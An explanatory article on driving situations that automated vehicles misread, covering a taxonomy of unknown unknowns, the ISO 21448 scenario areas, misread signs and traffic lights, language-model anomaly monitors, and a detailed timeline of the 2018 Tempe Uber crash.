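# Vehicle-level unknown unknowns: driving situations an autonomous vehicle misreads as something else

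## What counts as a vehicle's unknown unknown

An automated driving system (ADS), such as the one in a robotaxi, is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task without a human driver. Occasionally, an ADS meets a situation its developers did not prepare it for. If the software detects that it cannot interpret the situation, the vehicle can slow down, stop, or contact remote assistance, the staff who respond to a vehicle's requests or guide it from a distance. The outcome is worse when the software detects nothing unusual, because it has no category for the situation or mistakes it for a more familiar one, and the vehicle drives on without indicating any uncertainty.

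Engineers often call such situations "unknown unknowns", but the term doesn't specify who or what lacks the knowledge. A vehicle's designers may know that snow can fall in a warm city, even though nothing in its software represents snow. A pedestrian detector may miss a man whom another part of the same vehicle has located to within a few centimetres. *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles* (Madala and Do, 2021) distinguishes between what is unknown to a single machine-learning model, to the vehicle, and to the engineers and analysts behind it. A vehicle-level unknown is a situation that the vehicle as a whole is unfamiliar with or mistakes for something else, regardless of what its individual models report.

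### One encounter at a kerb

Suppose a vehicle is driving along a city street at 40 km/h, about 11 metres per second. A man is standing at the kerb beside a crossing 50 metres ahead. The vehicle has cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing the echoes of laser pulses. Most designs divide the work between sensing and braking into four stages: perception, tracking, prediction and planning.

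Perception means finding objects in the raw data. Several of the components that do this are learned, which means that engineers train them from data instead of writing their rules by hand. One learned component searches the camera images, draws a box around the man and labels it "pedestrian" with a score of, say, 0.93. Another finds an upright cluster of lidar points, half a metre wide and fifty metres away. Sensor fusion then combines camera, lidar and radar data into one account of the surroundings. Here that account contains one man, with his label from the camera and his distance from the lidar. Combining the data is harder when the sensors disagree, and someone has to decide beforehand what the system does in that case.

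Tracking follows objects over time. The sensors deliver new data perhaps ten times a second, and the tracker matches the man in the newest data with the man in the previous data, then calculates his speed and heading from the change in his position. Prediction uses that history to estimate what he will do next. The man has begun to walk towards the road, so the predictor might give a probability of 0.7 that he enters the crossing within three seconds and 0.3 that he stops at the edge. Planning uses those forecasts to choose the vehicle's own motion, in this case gentle braking. At a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs about 31 metres to stop, which leaves it less than two seconds to start braking.

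The planner in this design works from a list of objects and forecasts and has no other view of the street. Drop the man from the list and the crossing is, for the purposes of planning, empty; keeping up speed is then the correct choice on the information supplied. A dropout of a single frame costs about a metre, and a decent tracker bridges it. A misreading that persists for two seconds uses up the whole margin for gentle braking, and the later stages have nothing to correct it with. (Developers divide the work in different ways, and some train one large network to go from sensor data to a path, so the four stages describe functions more than separate programs.)

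A vehicle can misread a situation even when every part works as built. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), numbered ISO 21448 and usually called SOTIF, covers hazards that arise from gaps in the specification or limits of performance. An older family of standards, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed chip or a programming error. The causes SOTIF lists include the inability to perceive the surroundings correctly, as well as two that lie outside the detectors, the "heuristics used for fusion" and the decision-making algorithm.

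A triggering condition is the feature of a scenario that turns such a weakness into hazardous behaviour. ISO (2022) gives the example of an automated emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. Nothing in the car has failed, and the triggering condition is whatever led to the confusion, perhaps the angle or position of the sign.

### Knowledge and its gaps

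Madala and Do begin with a general account of what any agent knows, whether a person, an organisation or a machine. A vehicle's "knowledge" is shorthand for the information that its software can represent and act on.

Let U be everything there is to know. For a given agent, U splits into K, the knowledge the agent possesses, and N, the rest:

U = K ∪ N

K splits again, into direct knowledge D and indirect knowledge I. Direct knowledge is what the agent can readily comprehend on seeing an object, an action or an event. Indirect knowledge is what the agent infers from D. Formally,

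K = D ∪ I, with I = { f(x) | x ∈ P(D) and g(f(x)) ∈ V }

P(D) is the power set of D, the set of all its subsets, so x can be any combination of directly known items. The function f maps that combination to an inference, and g labels the inference "valid" or "invalid", the two members of V. For the man at the kerb, his position and his first step towards the road belong to D, and the inference that he is about to cross belongs to I.

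Because V contains "invalid" as well as "valid", a wrong inference also counts as part of I, and therefore of K. If the system wrongly infers from the same two facts that the man is just shifting his weight while he waits for a bus, that conclusion is also part of its knowledge. The scheme therefore allows for errors that come from what an agent knows as well as from what it doesn't know.

We can classify things by whether they are within the agent's knowledge and whether the agent identifies them when it encounters them. Combining these two distinctions gives four classes, which the table illustrates for an ADS.

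| | Within the agent's knowledge | Outside the agent's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent identifies it** | Known known: the system recognises the pedestrian correctly | Known unknown: a monitor registers that a model is uncertain about its input |
| **The agent does not identify it** | Unknown known: the system has the information to recognise the pedestrian and fails to use it | Unknown unknown: the system has nothing that corresponds to the situation, and nothing registers the lack |

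Known unknowns are the benign kind of ignorance. The agent has a few elements of direct knowledge, enough to register that something is there, but no inferences about it. A vehicle can then slow down or ask for help. Madala and Do write that unknown knowns lie mostly in I, since they are mostly things that an agent overlooked through poor analysis, an unexamined assumption or (in people) stress. Unknown unknowns lie entirely in N.

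A situation changes class once somebody exposes it. An unknown known becomes a known known after analysis. An unknown unknown usually becomes a known unknown first, because discovering that something exists is quicker than understanding it, but with enough expertise it can become a known known directly.

A vehicle's own outputs do not reliably show which class it is in, because a score like the 0.93 at the kerb may not measure how sure the system is. Madala warns about this in UL Solutions' *SOTIF Analysis of Machine Learning Models in Autonomous vehicles*, an undated interview from his later work as a functional safety engineer. He explains that engineers often treat a neural network's output probability as its confidence, but a network can give a high probability where confidence, properly measured, is low. A vehicle can therefore record a high score for a kind of object it was never trained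 on.

### The same gap in the model, the vehicle and the engineers

For a single model, an unknown known is something it can recognise but sometimes misses. Madala and Do describe a camera model that detects a pedestrian in one frame, so it evidently can recognise him, but misses him in the next. An unknown unknown is something absent from the model's training. If the training images lack people of a certain race or in a certain kind of clothing, the model may miss such people altogether. An unknown unknown for one model is not necessarily one for the vehicle. For example, a model trained only on traffic signs cannot recognise pedestrians, but this does no harm as long as another model in the same vehicle detects them.

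The vehicle's unknowns depend on how its parts fit together, and on sensor fusion in particular. Madala and Do give the example of a vehicle with cameras and a lidar whose software gives the cameras priority. If this vehicle approaches the man at the kerb, and the camera model misses him while the lidar detects him, the fusion rule discards the lidar's detection. The motion planner then receives data showing an empty crossing, and the vehicle keeps its speed. Madala and Do call this an unknown known of the vehicle, because the vehicle had the information that a pedestrian was present, but the order of priority kept it from having any effect.

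The rule exists because lidar also returns echoes from steam, spray and exhaust. A vehicle that braked for every unconfirmed cluster of points would brake constantly, much like the emergency braking system that stopped for a road sign. The rule prevents these false alarms but can make the vehicle dismiss a real person. A vehicle that instead slows whenever either sensor detects a person would stop for the man. Both vehicles could have the same camera model and make the same camera error on the same street, yet the pedestrian would be an unknown unknown for only one of them, a difference that no measurement of the camera model alone could show.

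Their example of a vehicle's unknown unknown is unexpected snow, which developers left out of its training because snow is improbable in the region where it drives. The vehicle has no experience of snow, and either cannot process the information or ignores it. No priority rule is suppressing a correct report. Snow hides the lane markings and the lidar returns echoes from the flakes, but the software has no way to represent snow as the cause of both.

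The engineers in this story know what snow is, but judged that it would not matter. Their vehicle may even have been safe on paper, since they could exclude snow from its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which they designed it to drive. But *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that limiting a vehicle to defined conditions is not enough, because someone or something, by default the autonomous system, must also keep it from operating outside them. To do that, the vehicle has to detect the snow. A vehicle that can detect snow but can't drive in it has a known unknown, and can pull over.

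Madala and Do illustrate an unknown unknown for the engineers with a vehicle that hits a pedestrian in a reflective costume, something nobody on the design team had encountered or planned for. They don't specify the mechanism, but a mirror-like surface can deflect laser pulses away from the lidar and show the camera a piece of the street where a person should be. The engineers have an unknown known if they know that people differ in race but assume, without checking, that the detector works equally well on everyone. With the flickering detector, the model's lapse between two frames is an unknown known for the model, but its cause is an unknown unknown for the engineers until someone finds the frame and studies it.

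### Unfamiliar or misread

The scheme has two weak points, and both affect how to apply it to real accidents.

The first is a mismatch between definitions. When Madala and Do introduce a vehicle's unknowns, they include both situations unfamiliar to the vehicle and situations it has "misinterpreted" as something else. But their definition of unknown unknowns covers only situations with which the vehicle is "completely unfamiliar", those it cannot process or ignores. Their unknown knowns cover cases where one sensor is right but the software relies on another. Much misinterpretation fits neither definition. In the road sign example, the braking system processed the information, reached a definite but wrong conclusion and acted on it, and there may have been no second sensor with the right answer.

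In practice, unfamiliar and misread situations overlap. A classifier with a fixed list of categories usually has to put every object into one of them, so it often confidently mistakes a wholly new object for an ordinary one. It can also misclassify a familiar object because of the light or the angle. An observer on the pavement would see no difference between these errors, but they need different fixes because only in the second case does the vehicle already have the right category. The following sections include both kinds of case and use "vehicle-level unknown" for either. They reserve "unknown unknown" for a situation the vehicle had no knowledge of, where nothing on board detected that lack of knowledge.

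The second weak point concerns how the engineers' ignorance relates to the vehicle's. Madala and Do state that elements of the ODD unknown to the engineers remain unknown unknowns for the vehicle and its models, because no design criterion took account of them. A few lines later they observe that machine-learning models generalise and can produce the right output for an input on which nobody trained or validated them, so the vehicle's unknowns need not match the engineers'. These two claims contradict each other unless they are qualified. A detector that has learned from many thousands of walking people may well recognise the man in the reflective costume by his gait or his uncovered shoes, and the vehicle would then stop even though the engineers did not know such costumes existed.

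The sensible reading is that when engineers do not know about a situation, they have no assurance that the vehicle will cope with it, although it may. Conversely, Madala says in the UL Solutions interview that a vehicle does not necessarily know about something just because an engineer does. He adds that engineers tend to assume pedestrians never cross a highway, although public statistics show that around 18% of pedestrian deaths in the United States occur on freeways and highways.

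Madala and Do also argue that if vehicles used only robust, non-stochastic algorithms, the vehicle's unknowns and the engineers' would coincide, and that machine learning makes them differ. This seems too strong, because hand-written rules interact with one another and with the street in ways that engineers do not work out in advance. The rule that put cameras ahead of lidar is deterministic, and the engineers who wrote it knew it well, but they could still fail to foresee a situation in which it would make the vehicle disregard a pedestrian. There is therefore no reason to expect vehicle-level unknowns to come only from the learned parts.

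### Whose knowledge the four SOTIF areas describe

Safety engineers use ISO 21448's classification far more widely than Madala and Do's scheme. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. Area 1 holds the known scenarios that are not hazardous, area 2 the known hazardous ones, area 3 the unknown hazardous ones, and area 4 the unknown ones that are not hazardous.

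Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, describe what the standard requires of developers for areas 2 and 3. For area 2, developers evaluate the risk and reduce it to an acceptable level by modifying the function. They cannot modify a function to suit scenarios they have not thought of, so for area 3 they rely on verification and validation, and must show through statistics-based testing that the remaining risk is low enough. The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their danger, which depends on how often they occur and how severe the harm is.

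The diagram does not specify who must know of a scenario for it to count as "known". *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the axis as the prior knowledge "one may have" of a scenario's occurrence, without identifying the "one". Madala and Do report that people usually take it to mean the engineers and analysts. The wording of the ISO standard supports this reading, because it notes that a gap in a specification can be known or unknown "at a given point in the system lifecycle", which makes sense for a development team but hardly for a car. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2023), one of several other taxonomies, likewise locates known and unknown unknowns in the developing organisation's models of its system.

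*Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues, 2020) is a partial exception. It defines unknown scenarios from the vehicle's point of view, as those that can occur in reality but that nobody has tested the vehicle against. It also gives a good reason why some will always remain. To write down an ODD, developers have to divide the world into relevant and irrelevant parts, and since anything physically possible can happen, every such division is wrong somewhere. The paper's example of something a team might leave out is a cyclist on a highway. But this definition depends on what the engineers tested, and a vehicle can generalise well enough to handle an untested scenario without trouble.

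If the areas describe the engineers' knowledge, not all vehicle-level unknowns lie in area 3. The snowfall could be in area 2, known and hazardous, even though the vehicle cannot recognise it. The reflective costume starts in area 3 and moves to area 2 once an analyst understands what happened in the first collision, but the vehicles in the fleet still cannot recognise it. Only changing the software or sensors, or restricting where the vehicles drive, changes the risk on the road.

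### A question to put to each case

Accident reports tend to describe what a vehicle did, and many different weaknesses can lie behind the same conduct. One question helps to separate them: *if each learned component had given the right output, would the vehicle still have acted wrongly?*

For the man at the kerb, the answer is no, because the vehicle would have braked if the camera model had found him. The fusion rule also contributed, since under a different rule the camera's miss would have been harmless. ISO calls this kind of weakness a multiple-point functional insufficiency, meaning that it leads to hazardous behaviour only together with weaknesses in other elements. Other parts of the system can therefore share the blame even when the answer is no. That answer means that a sufficiently thorough test of the component could have found the error, though not its consequence.

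An occluded pedestrian can count as an unknown unknown. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) describes a vehicle passing a row of parked vehicles with a pedestrian hidden behind them. Even if every detector is perfect, the vehicle detects only the parked vehicles and passes at full speed just as the pedestrian steps out. More training images of pedestrians would not have helped, because the pedestrian was not visible. The paper traces the hazard to the specification, which never mentioned occluded areas that might contain people. It proposes including occlusions in the vehicle's model of the world and requiring, as a separate competence, that the vehicle respond to road users it cannot yet see.

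Whether a learned component was at fault in this example depends on what "right" means. It is more useful to let "right" mean correct for the task the developers gave the component than to let it mean whatever output would have prevented the crash. A detector whose task is to report visible pedestrians is then right when it reports none behind a van. Under the second meaning, a learned component would be at fault in almost any accident. In this one, the predictor could be blamed for not forecasting a person behind the parked vehicles. The snowfall is harder to classify by task, because no component had been given the task of recognising snow. The lane detector may have failed at its own task, but the more basic gap is that no part of the vehicle, learned or otherwise, had a task that covered the conditions it was driving in.

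Evidence about what counts as a vehicle's unknown unknown comes mostly from accident investigations and recall reports. In the United States, a manufacturer that determines that its vehicles have a safety defect must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days. The notice is called a Part 573 report, after the federal regulation that requires it. The report covers the defect, the number of vehicles affected, the events that led to the manufacturer's decision that a defect exists, and the remedy. Software defects must be reported too, and the remedy for an automated driving system is often a software update.

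These reports are valuable because the company itself has to describe what its vehicles did wrong, but they are short and the company chooses the wording. Few include what each component output in the seconds before a collision, so readers often have to infer the answer to the question from the description of the defect and the fix. A new rule in the planner is some evidence that the outputs reaching it were adequate, but a company may also patch the planner because that is quicker than retraining a detector.

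## Real objects out of place: the moon, printed signs and traffic lights on a truck

Some of the best-known misreadings come from cars with driver assistance rather than an automated driving system. In the two Teslas and the BMW described below, software controlled the speed, and in the Teslas the steering too, while a human driver had to supervise it and correct its mistakes. Both Tesla cases rest on videos that owners posted online, and the BMW case rests on a driver's account to a newspaper and the manufacturer's reply, all of which is weaker evidence than a recall report. The cases are still useful because the camera picked up something that was really there, which makes it easier to see where the reading went wrong.

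### Three reports from drivers

In July 2021 a Tesla owner posted a video of his car's screen showing the low moon, which looked unusually yellow that night, as a yellow traffic light. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Feature Mistakes Moon For Yellow Traffic Light* quotes him complaining that the car kept trying to slow down. SlashGear's *Tesla Autopilot System Thinks The Moon Is A Yellow Light* reports that the speed on the screen did not appear to change, though the owner, when asked, said the slowing was slight but noticeable. Levin, in *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon, billboards*, adds reports from other owners whose cars misread billboards and Burger King signs.

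A few weeks earlier, the owner of a Tesla Model 3 had posted a video of his car travelling at more than 80 mph while its screen showed a continuous stream of traffic lights flying out of the truck ahead. Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?* reports that a second video from the same owner showed the truck was carrying deactivated traffic lights. The software probably treated every traffic light as fixed to the road, so each detected light fell behind the moving car and the next image produced a new one a little farther on.

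The BMW case was more dangerous. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *BMW Fiasco* retells a Sunday Times report about a BMW X5 that began to accelerate towards 110 mph in an Essex village with a 30 mph limit. The car's Speed Limit Assist feature adjusts its speed to the limit it detects. BMW told the driver that the car had no fault and that the sensor had been "picking up writing or numbers on the side of the road". Business Insider relays a similar account from the owner of a Volkswagen Tiguan, which read the limit on a 30 mph street as 100 mph and sped up.

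Independent tests make these accounts easier to believe. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, drove several cars on public roads and compared the speed limits they displayed with the real ones. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports that the best performer, a BMW i5, was right over 98% of the distance but at only 90.3% of the places where the limit changed. All the cars displayed some limits that are not legal in the UK, such as 5 and 100 mph. Auto Express reports that the Tesla's errors were usually 10 mph, while the BMW's were much larger.

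### A wrong label and a right label with the wrong meaning

The detector mislabelled the moon as a traffic light. With the correct label, the car would have had no reason to slow down. Testing the detector on images of low, yellow moons would reveal the error, and adding more such images to its training data might well fix it.

The truck was carrying real traffic lights. *Tesla vs. Stoplights* (2021), a short blog post on the case, remarks that one could argue the computer was "doing it right". If the detector's task was to find traffic lights, it did so, and training it on more pictures of traffic lights would only make it better at finding the cargo. The car lacked a way to tell that these lights controlled nothing. Working signals stand still and these moved along a highway with the truck, so the car may have had the information to work this out, which would make the lights an unknown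 known.

Tesla North's *Video Shows How Tesla Autopilot Handles a Moving Stop Sign* (2020) describes a Tesla that followed a vehicle with a stop sign attached to its rear and did not treat the sign as a real one. This is again a single owner's video, on a site for Tesla enthusiasts. If the video is representative, Tesla's software could discount a moving stop sign a year before it displayed moving traffic lights as real.

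The BMW case could be of either kind, because BMW's phrase "writing or numbers" fits both. If the camera read a house number as a speed limit, the label was wrong. But Which?, the British consumer organisation, notes that speed-assist systems often react to signs for parallel roads. If the BMW did that, the number was a real speed limit for another road.

The difference matters less for the remedy than one might expect. The camera's error became hazardous because the car acted on the reading without checking it. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said in an article carried by the Edge AI and Vision Alliance that the car could have compared the reading with the limit on a map, the national maximum and the speed of other traffic, then used the lowest value. Even the simplest of these checks, against the UK's national maximum of 70 mph, would have rejected 110.

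### A language model as a monitor

A check against the national speed limit works only for speed limits, and nobody can write a separate check for every object that might turn up in the wrong place. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) proposes a general check. Its motivating examples are the truck carrying traffic lights and a report of Teslas braking for stop signs pictured on billboards. According to the paper, the truck made Autopilot disengage, which goes beyond what Futurism describes in the owner's video. The paper calls such scenes semantic anomalies, meaning inputs that are unusual for the system as a whole although each object in them is familiar. Training datasets for detectors often do not distinguish working traffic lights from ones a driver should ignore, so a detector can correctly and confidently identify a light on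 a truck as a traffic light. A monitor that checks for low confidence may then raise no alarm.

Their monitor runs twice a second. It first passes the camera image to OWL-ViT, an open-vocabulary detector, meaning one that searches an image for whatever phrases its users supply. The researchers supplied a long list of objects combined with settings such as "near the road". Software turns the detections into a plain list and inserts it into a fixed prompt for a large language model, in this case OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The prompt casts the model as the fault monitor of a camera-based autonomous vehicle and has it answer four questions about each object:

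- Is it common to see this while driving?
- Can it influence the vehicle's behaviour?
- Can the vehicle drive safely in its presence?
- Can it cause unpredictable or unsafe manoeuvres?

The model then classifies each object, and finally the whole scene, as normal or anomalous. In the prompt's worked example, a pedestrian carrying a bright green balloon counts as an anomaly because the vehicle might mistake the balloon for a green light.

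Elhafsi and colleagues tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator. Twenty scenes contained ordinary stop signs or traffic lights. Another sixteen had a stop sign pictured on a billboard or poster, eighteen had a truck carrying a traffic light, and fifteen had something bizarre in the next lane, such as an elephant or a boat. The simulated vehicle obeyed whatever signs and lights its detector reported, and according to the paper, every edge case made it stop somewhere unsafe, such as on a freeway.

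The monitor caught 92% of the anomalies: all of the bizarre objects, 94% of the images of stop signs and 84% of the lights on trucks. It also flagged 22% of the observations in which no anomaly was visible, and 46% of those in ordinary scenes with working traffic lights. At two observations a second, the 46% rate means nearly one false alarm every second.

The scoring inflates the first figure. The researchers counted a single alert while an anomaly was in view as a hit, but counted false alarms separately for every half-second. If an anomaly stays in view for five seconds, a monitor that flags 22% of observations at random will flag it at least once about 92% of the time. The comparison with older methods is therefore more informative. SCOD, which estimates how uncertain the object detector is, caught 30% of the anomalies. Another method uses the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far an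 image's features lie from those of normal drives. It caught 48% while raising false alarms on 21% of normal observations, almost the same rate as the language model, so the scoring alone is unlikely to explain the language model's lead.

Most of the monitor's errors came from OWL-ViT, which sometimes reported objects that were not there and described at least one real stop sign as a picture on a billboard. When the researchers replaced its output with the simulator's correct descriptions, the monitor caught every anomaly and the false-alarm rate fell to 8%. The language model also made mistakes. It flagged a building by the road because the building might block the view, and it passed one pictured stop sign as normal on the grounds that an autonomous vehicle should recognise and obey stop signs. In both cases, changing the order of the objects in the prompt reversed the answer.

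Better descriptions would not solve another problem with the monitor. It assesses whether a scene might confuse vehicles in general, without information about what this particular vehicle can handle. In the same paper's experiment with a robot arm and objects that resembled the ones it had to pick up, the monitor flagged 113 of the 136 runs in which the arm failed, but also 103 of the 114 in which it succeeded.

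### Faster models, and models that take images

Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, addressed both this difficulty and the problem of speed. GPT-4 took about 19 seconds on average to analyse a scene, and a car at 80 mph covers almost 700 metres in that time. Their system first compares a numerical summary of the scene with records of the robot's own uneventful experience, which takes a fraction of a second. It sends the scene to the large model only if it is unlike anything in those records. While the model analyses the scene, the planner keeps the robot on a path from which it can still reach several safe fallbacks. In simulated drone flights, this planner always reached the fallback that the model chose, while a planner that started planning its escape only after the danger had appeared did so 15% of the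 time.

Later work used vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, so the image itself could replace the written list of objects. Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, tested about thirty of these models on real driving photographs. When asked only whether a scene was anomalous, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash detected 62% of the anomalies. It detected 90% when prompted to first describe the street, the signs and signals, the movable objects and the weather, but this took five queries and nearly 18 seconds. The researchers then used the slow method to help label thousands of images and trained a much smaller model on them. It answers in 0.08 seconds and reached 93.8% accuracy, higher than any of the larger models.

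Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, aimed for a monitor that could run on board. It answers in about half a second. Their safety analysis requires it to catch at least 90% of hazards and to be right in at least 80% of its alarms. On video clips from practice material for the British driving theory test, it caught 77% of hazards and was right in 38% of its alarms. They count the 80% target as met, but based on still photographs of damaged road surfaces, which included no misread signals. They conclude that the monitor must not be the only safety layer.

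Several of the same researchers then changed the monitor to evaluate the vehicle's response. Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, point out that a strange scene is harmless if the vehicle responds to it correctly. Their model receives the part of a clip before the vehicle's decisive response, predicts what the vehicle should do, and compares this prediction with what the vehicle did. Stopping for a stop sign on a billboard counts as an anomaly, but driving past it does not. This version takes a median of 47 seconds per clip, which is far too slow to intervene.

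The table puts the results on a common footing. The tests differ too much for a ranking.

| Monitor | Test material | Anomalies caught | Normal cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elhafsi and colleagues | Simulated drives | 92% | 22% |
| Brusnicki and colleagues, small model | Real photographs, half of them anomalous | 91% | about 3% |
| Runwal and colleagues | Driving-theory video | 77% | 47% |
| Adejumo and colleagues | Computer-generated video | 77% | 12% |

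If one scene in a thousand on a real road were anomalous, a monitor with that detection rate and a 3% false-alarm rate would raise about 33 false alarms for each real anomaly it caught. The 3% may also be optimistic for new situations, because Brusnicki and colleagues drew their training and test images from the same dataset. When Adejumo and colleagues trained a model on some of their clips, it scored 94% on other clips of the same scenarios but only about 73% on scenarios absent from its training data, which is the relevant test for unknown unknowns.

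Their results also differ by type of error. In one version of the test, the monitor caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a picture, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard that looked unusual, such as a charged fire hose lying across the lane. The moon and the truck belong to the first group. Half of the mistakes in that version came from scenes with murals.

### Whether the monitor has the same blind spots

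A monitor helps only if it catches scenes that the vehicle misreads. Suppose a vehicle misreads one unusual scene in a hundred, and its monitor misses one in ten. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, both fail on one scene in a thousand. If the monitor misses every scene that the vehicle misreads, the figure stays at one in a hundred.

General models and driving models probably make some of the same mistakes, because both learn from pictures of the world as it usually looks, where rare arrangements seldom appear. The language model that judged the picture of a stop sign to be normal, because vehicles should obey stop signs, repeated the vehicle's mistake. In a separate test on ordinary scenes, Elhafsi and colleagues' monitor detected only 9% of the plain errors made by the vehicle's object detector.

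The most direct test of the objection uses scenes that have already misled real vehicles. Loukas, Bassir and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, collected twelve, including a truck carrying inactive traffic lights, and gave descriptions of them to four language models. Most of the models classified most of the scenes as anomalies, although their stated confidence for the truck ranged from 18% to 85%. However, the researchers had already added phrases such as "maintenance truck carrying portable traffic lights" to the detector's vocabulary. They could only do this for cases they knew about, so the result is weak evidence about cases nobody has thought of. The vision-language studies have a milder form of the same problem. Gemini drafted the labels that Brusnicki and colleagues used and two people corrected them, so an anomaly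 that both Gemini and the reviewers missed would count as normal.

Elhafsi and colleagues reply that different monitors can catch each other's misses. SCOD was poor at detecting semantic anomalies but detected 80% of the object detector's errors, with false alarms in 46% of the correct cases. This is decent evidence that the two methods fail on different scenes, though the paper does not test them together. Another option is the method of Sinha and colleagues, which compares a scene with a record of normal past experience and so can flag a strange thing without identifying it. In their text-based tests, it beat GPT-4 once the record covered enough normal objects. It still depends on a description that captures what is odd. If the description includes the traffic light but omits the truck, the scene matches thousands of uneventful ones.

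Koopman's cross-checks avoid shared training data, since a map does not misread a sign. Maps can also be wrong, and Which? lists outdated map data among the common causes of wrong speed limits. Colin Barnden, an industry analyst whom the BMW article also quotes, says his car's map and camera have often shown different limits, both wrong. Even then, the disagreement is useful because it turns the misreading into a known unknown, and a car that detects the disagreement can hold its speed and let the driver decide.

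## Motion predicted wrongly: a woman with a bicycle, a towed pickup and an articulated bus

A vehicle can locate an object correctly, follow it for several seconds and still be wrong about where it will go next. Such errors contributed to a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and to minor collisions in San Francisco and Phoenix in 2023. The evidence for these cases is stronger than for the moon and the truck of traffic lights, because federal investigators reconstructed the Tempe crash from the car's data and the companies described the other collisions in recall reports.

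### How the type of object enters a forecast

A forecast depends on what kind of object it concerns and how that object has moved so far. Bayes' rule gives a simplified way to write down how the two combine, though a company's software need not work this way internally:

P(path | type, track) ∝ P(path | type) × P(track | path)

The track is the series of positions the vehicle has recorded for the object. The first factor on the right is the expectation that comes with the label, for example that a cyclist in a traffic lane will probably ride along it. The second factor measures how well the recorded positions fit a given path. If the cyclist moves a metre and a half sideways every second, the positions fit a path across the road much better than one along it, so the forecast shifts towards the path across.

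This correction fails when there is no track, because the second factor is then the same for every path and the forecast depends only on the label. It also fails for any path to which the developers gave zero probability for that type of object. However long the object is tracked, that path's probability stays at zero, because zero times any number is zero.

Developers have a good reason to rely on an object's type, since a short track is poor evidence of speed. If each position is accurate to 20 centimetres, a speed calculated from two positions a tenth of a second apart can be wrong by as much as 4 metres per second, more than twice walking pace. Over a full second the error shrinks to 0.4 metres per second, which makes it easy to tell a person crossing the road from one standing in it.

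### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across the northbound lanes of North Mill Avenue in Tempe, at a place without a crosswalk. Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, had fitted the car with an experimental automated driving system (ADS). The ADS was driving, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency.

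Uber's software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. It then assigned most objects a goal. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was generally to travel along that lane in the direction of traffic. An object labelled "other" had no goal. The software treated it as stationary, and as an obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path.

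The software predicted an object's path from the goal and the object's previously recorded positions, called its tracking history. But whenever the label changed, it stopped using that history and treated the object as new. The table gives the investigators' timeline.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Forecast and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | No path; not in the car's way |
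| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary; not in the car's way |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary; not in the car's way |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and travelling along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the car's way |
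| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible; the software suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
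| 0.02 | 39.0 | | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had already been slowing, but until the last fifth of a second before the impact this was for a planned right turn at the next junction, not in response to Herzberg.

#### Wrong labels and rules that made them worse

The ADS reported no sensor failure. It first detected Herzberg from about 350 feet (107 metres) away and tracked her until the impact, but it never labelled her a pedestrian. The label "bicycle" was partly correct, since she had one with her. The investigators do not explain why the classifier failed. Darkness may have contributed. Herzberg becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before the impact, and the timeline lists radar or lidar as the source of every label.

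Between 5.2 and 1.5 seconds before the impact, the software repeatedly predicted that a woman walking across the road would stay where she was. These forecasts were wrong partly because the software followed its rules. At 5.2 seconds the radar had already estimated her speed, but the software treated the lidar's detection as a new object with no history. At 4.2 and 2.6 seconds, and at each label change in between, the software had just relabeled her and so could not use her earlier positions.

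A steadier label might not have helped. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had kept its latest label long enough to use some of Herzberg's tracking history, but only about 0.3 and 0.1 seconds of it. Both times it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, the default under its rules for a vehicle or a bicycle. With positions accurate to 20 centimetres, so short a history would barely show that she was moving sideways.

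At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software again treated Herzberg as an unknown object and so assumed she was stationary. It placed her at the left of the car's lane and planned to pass on the right. She was walking from left to right, so the plan would have taken the car towards where she was heading. Three tenths of a second later, the plan was no longer feasible.

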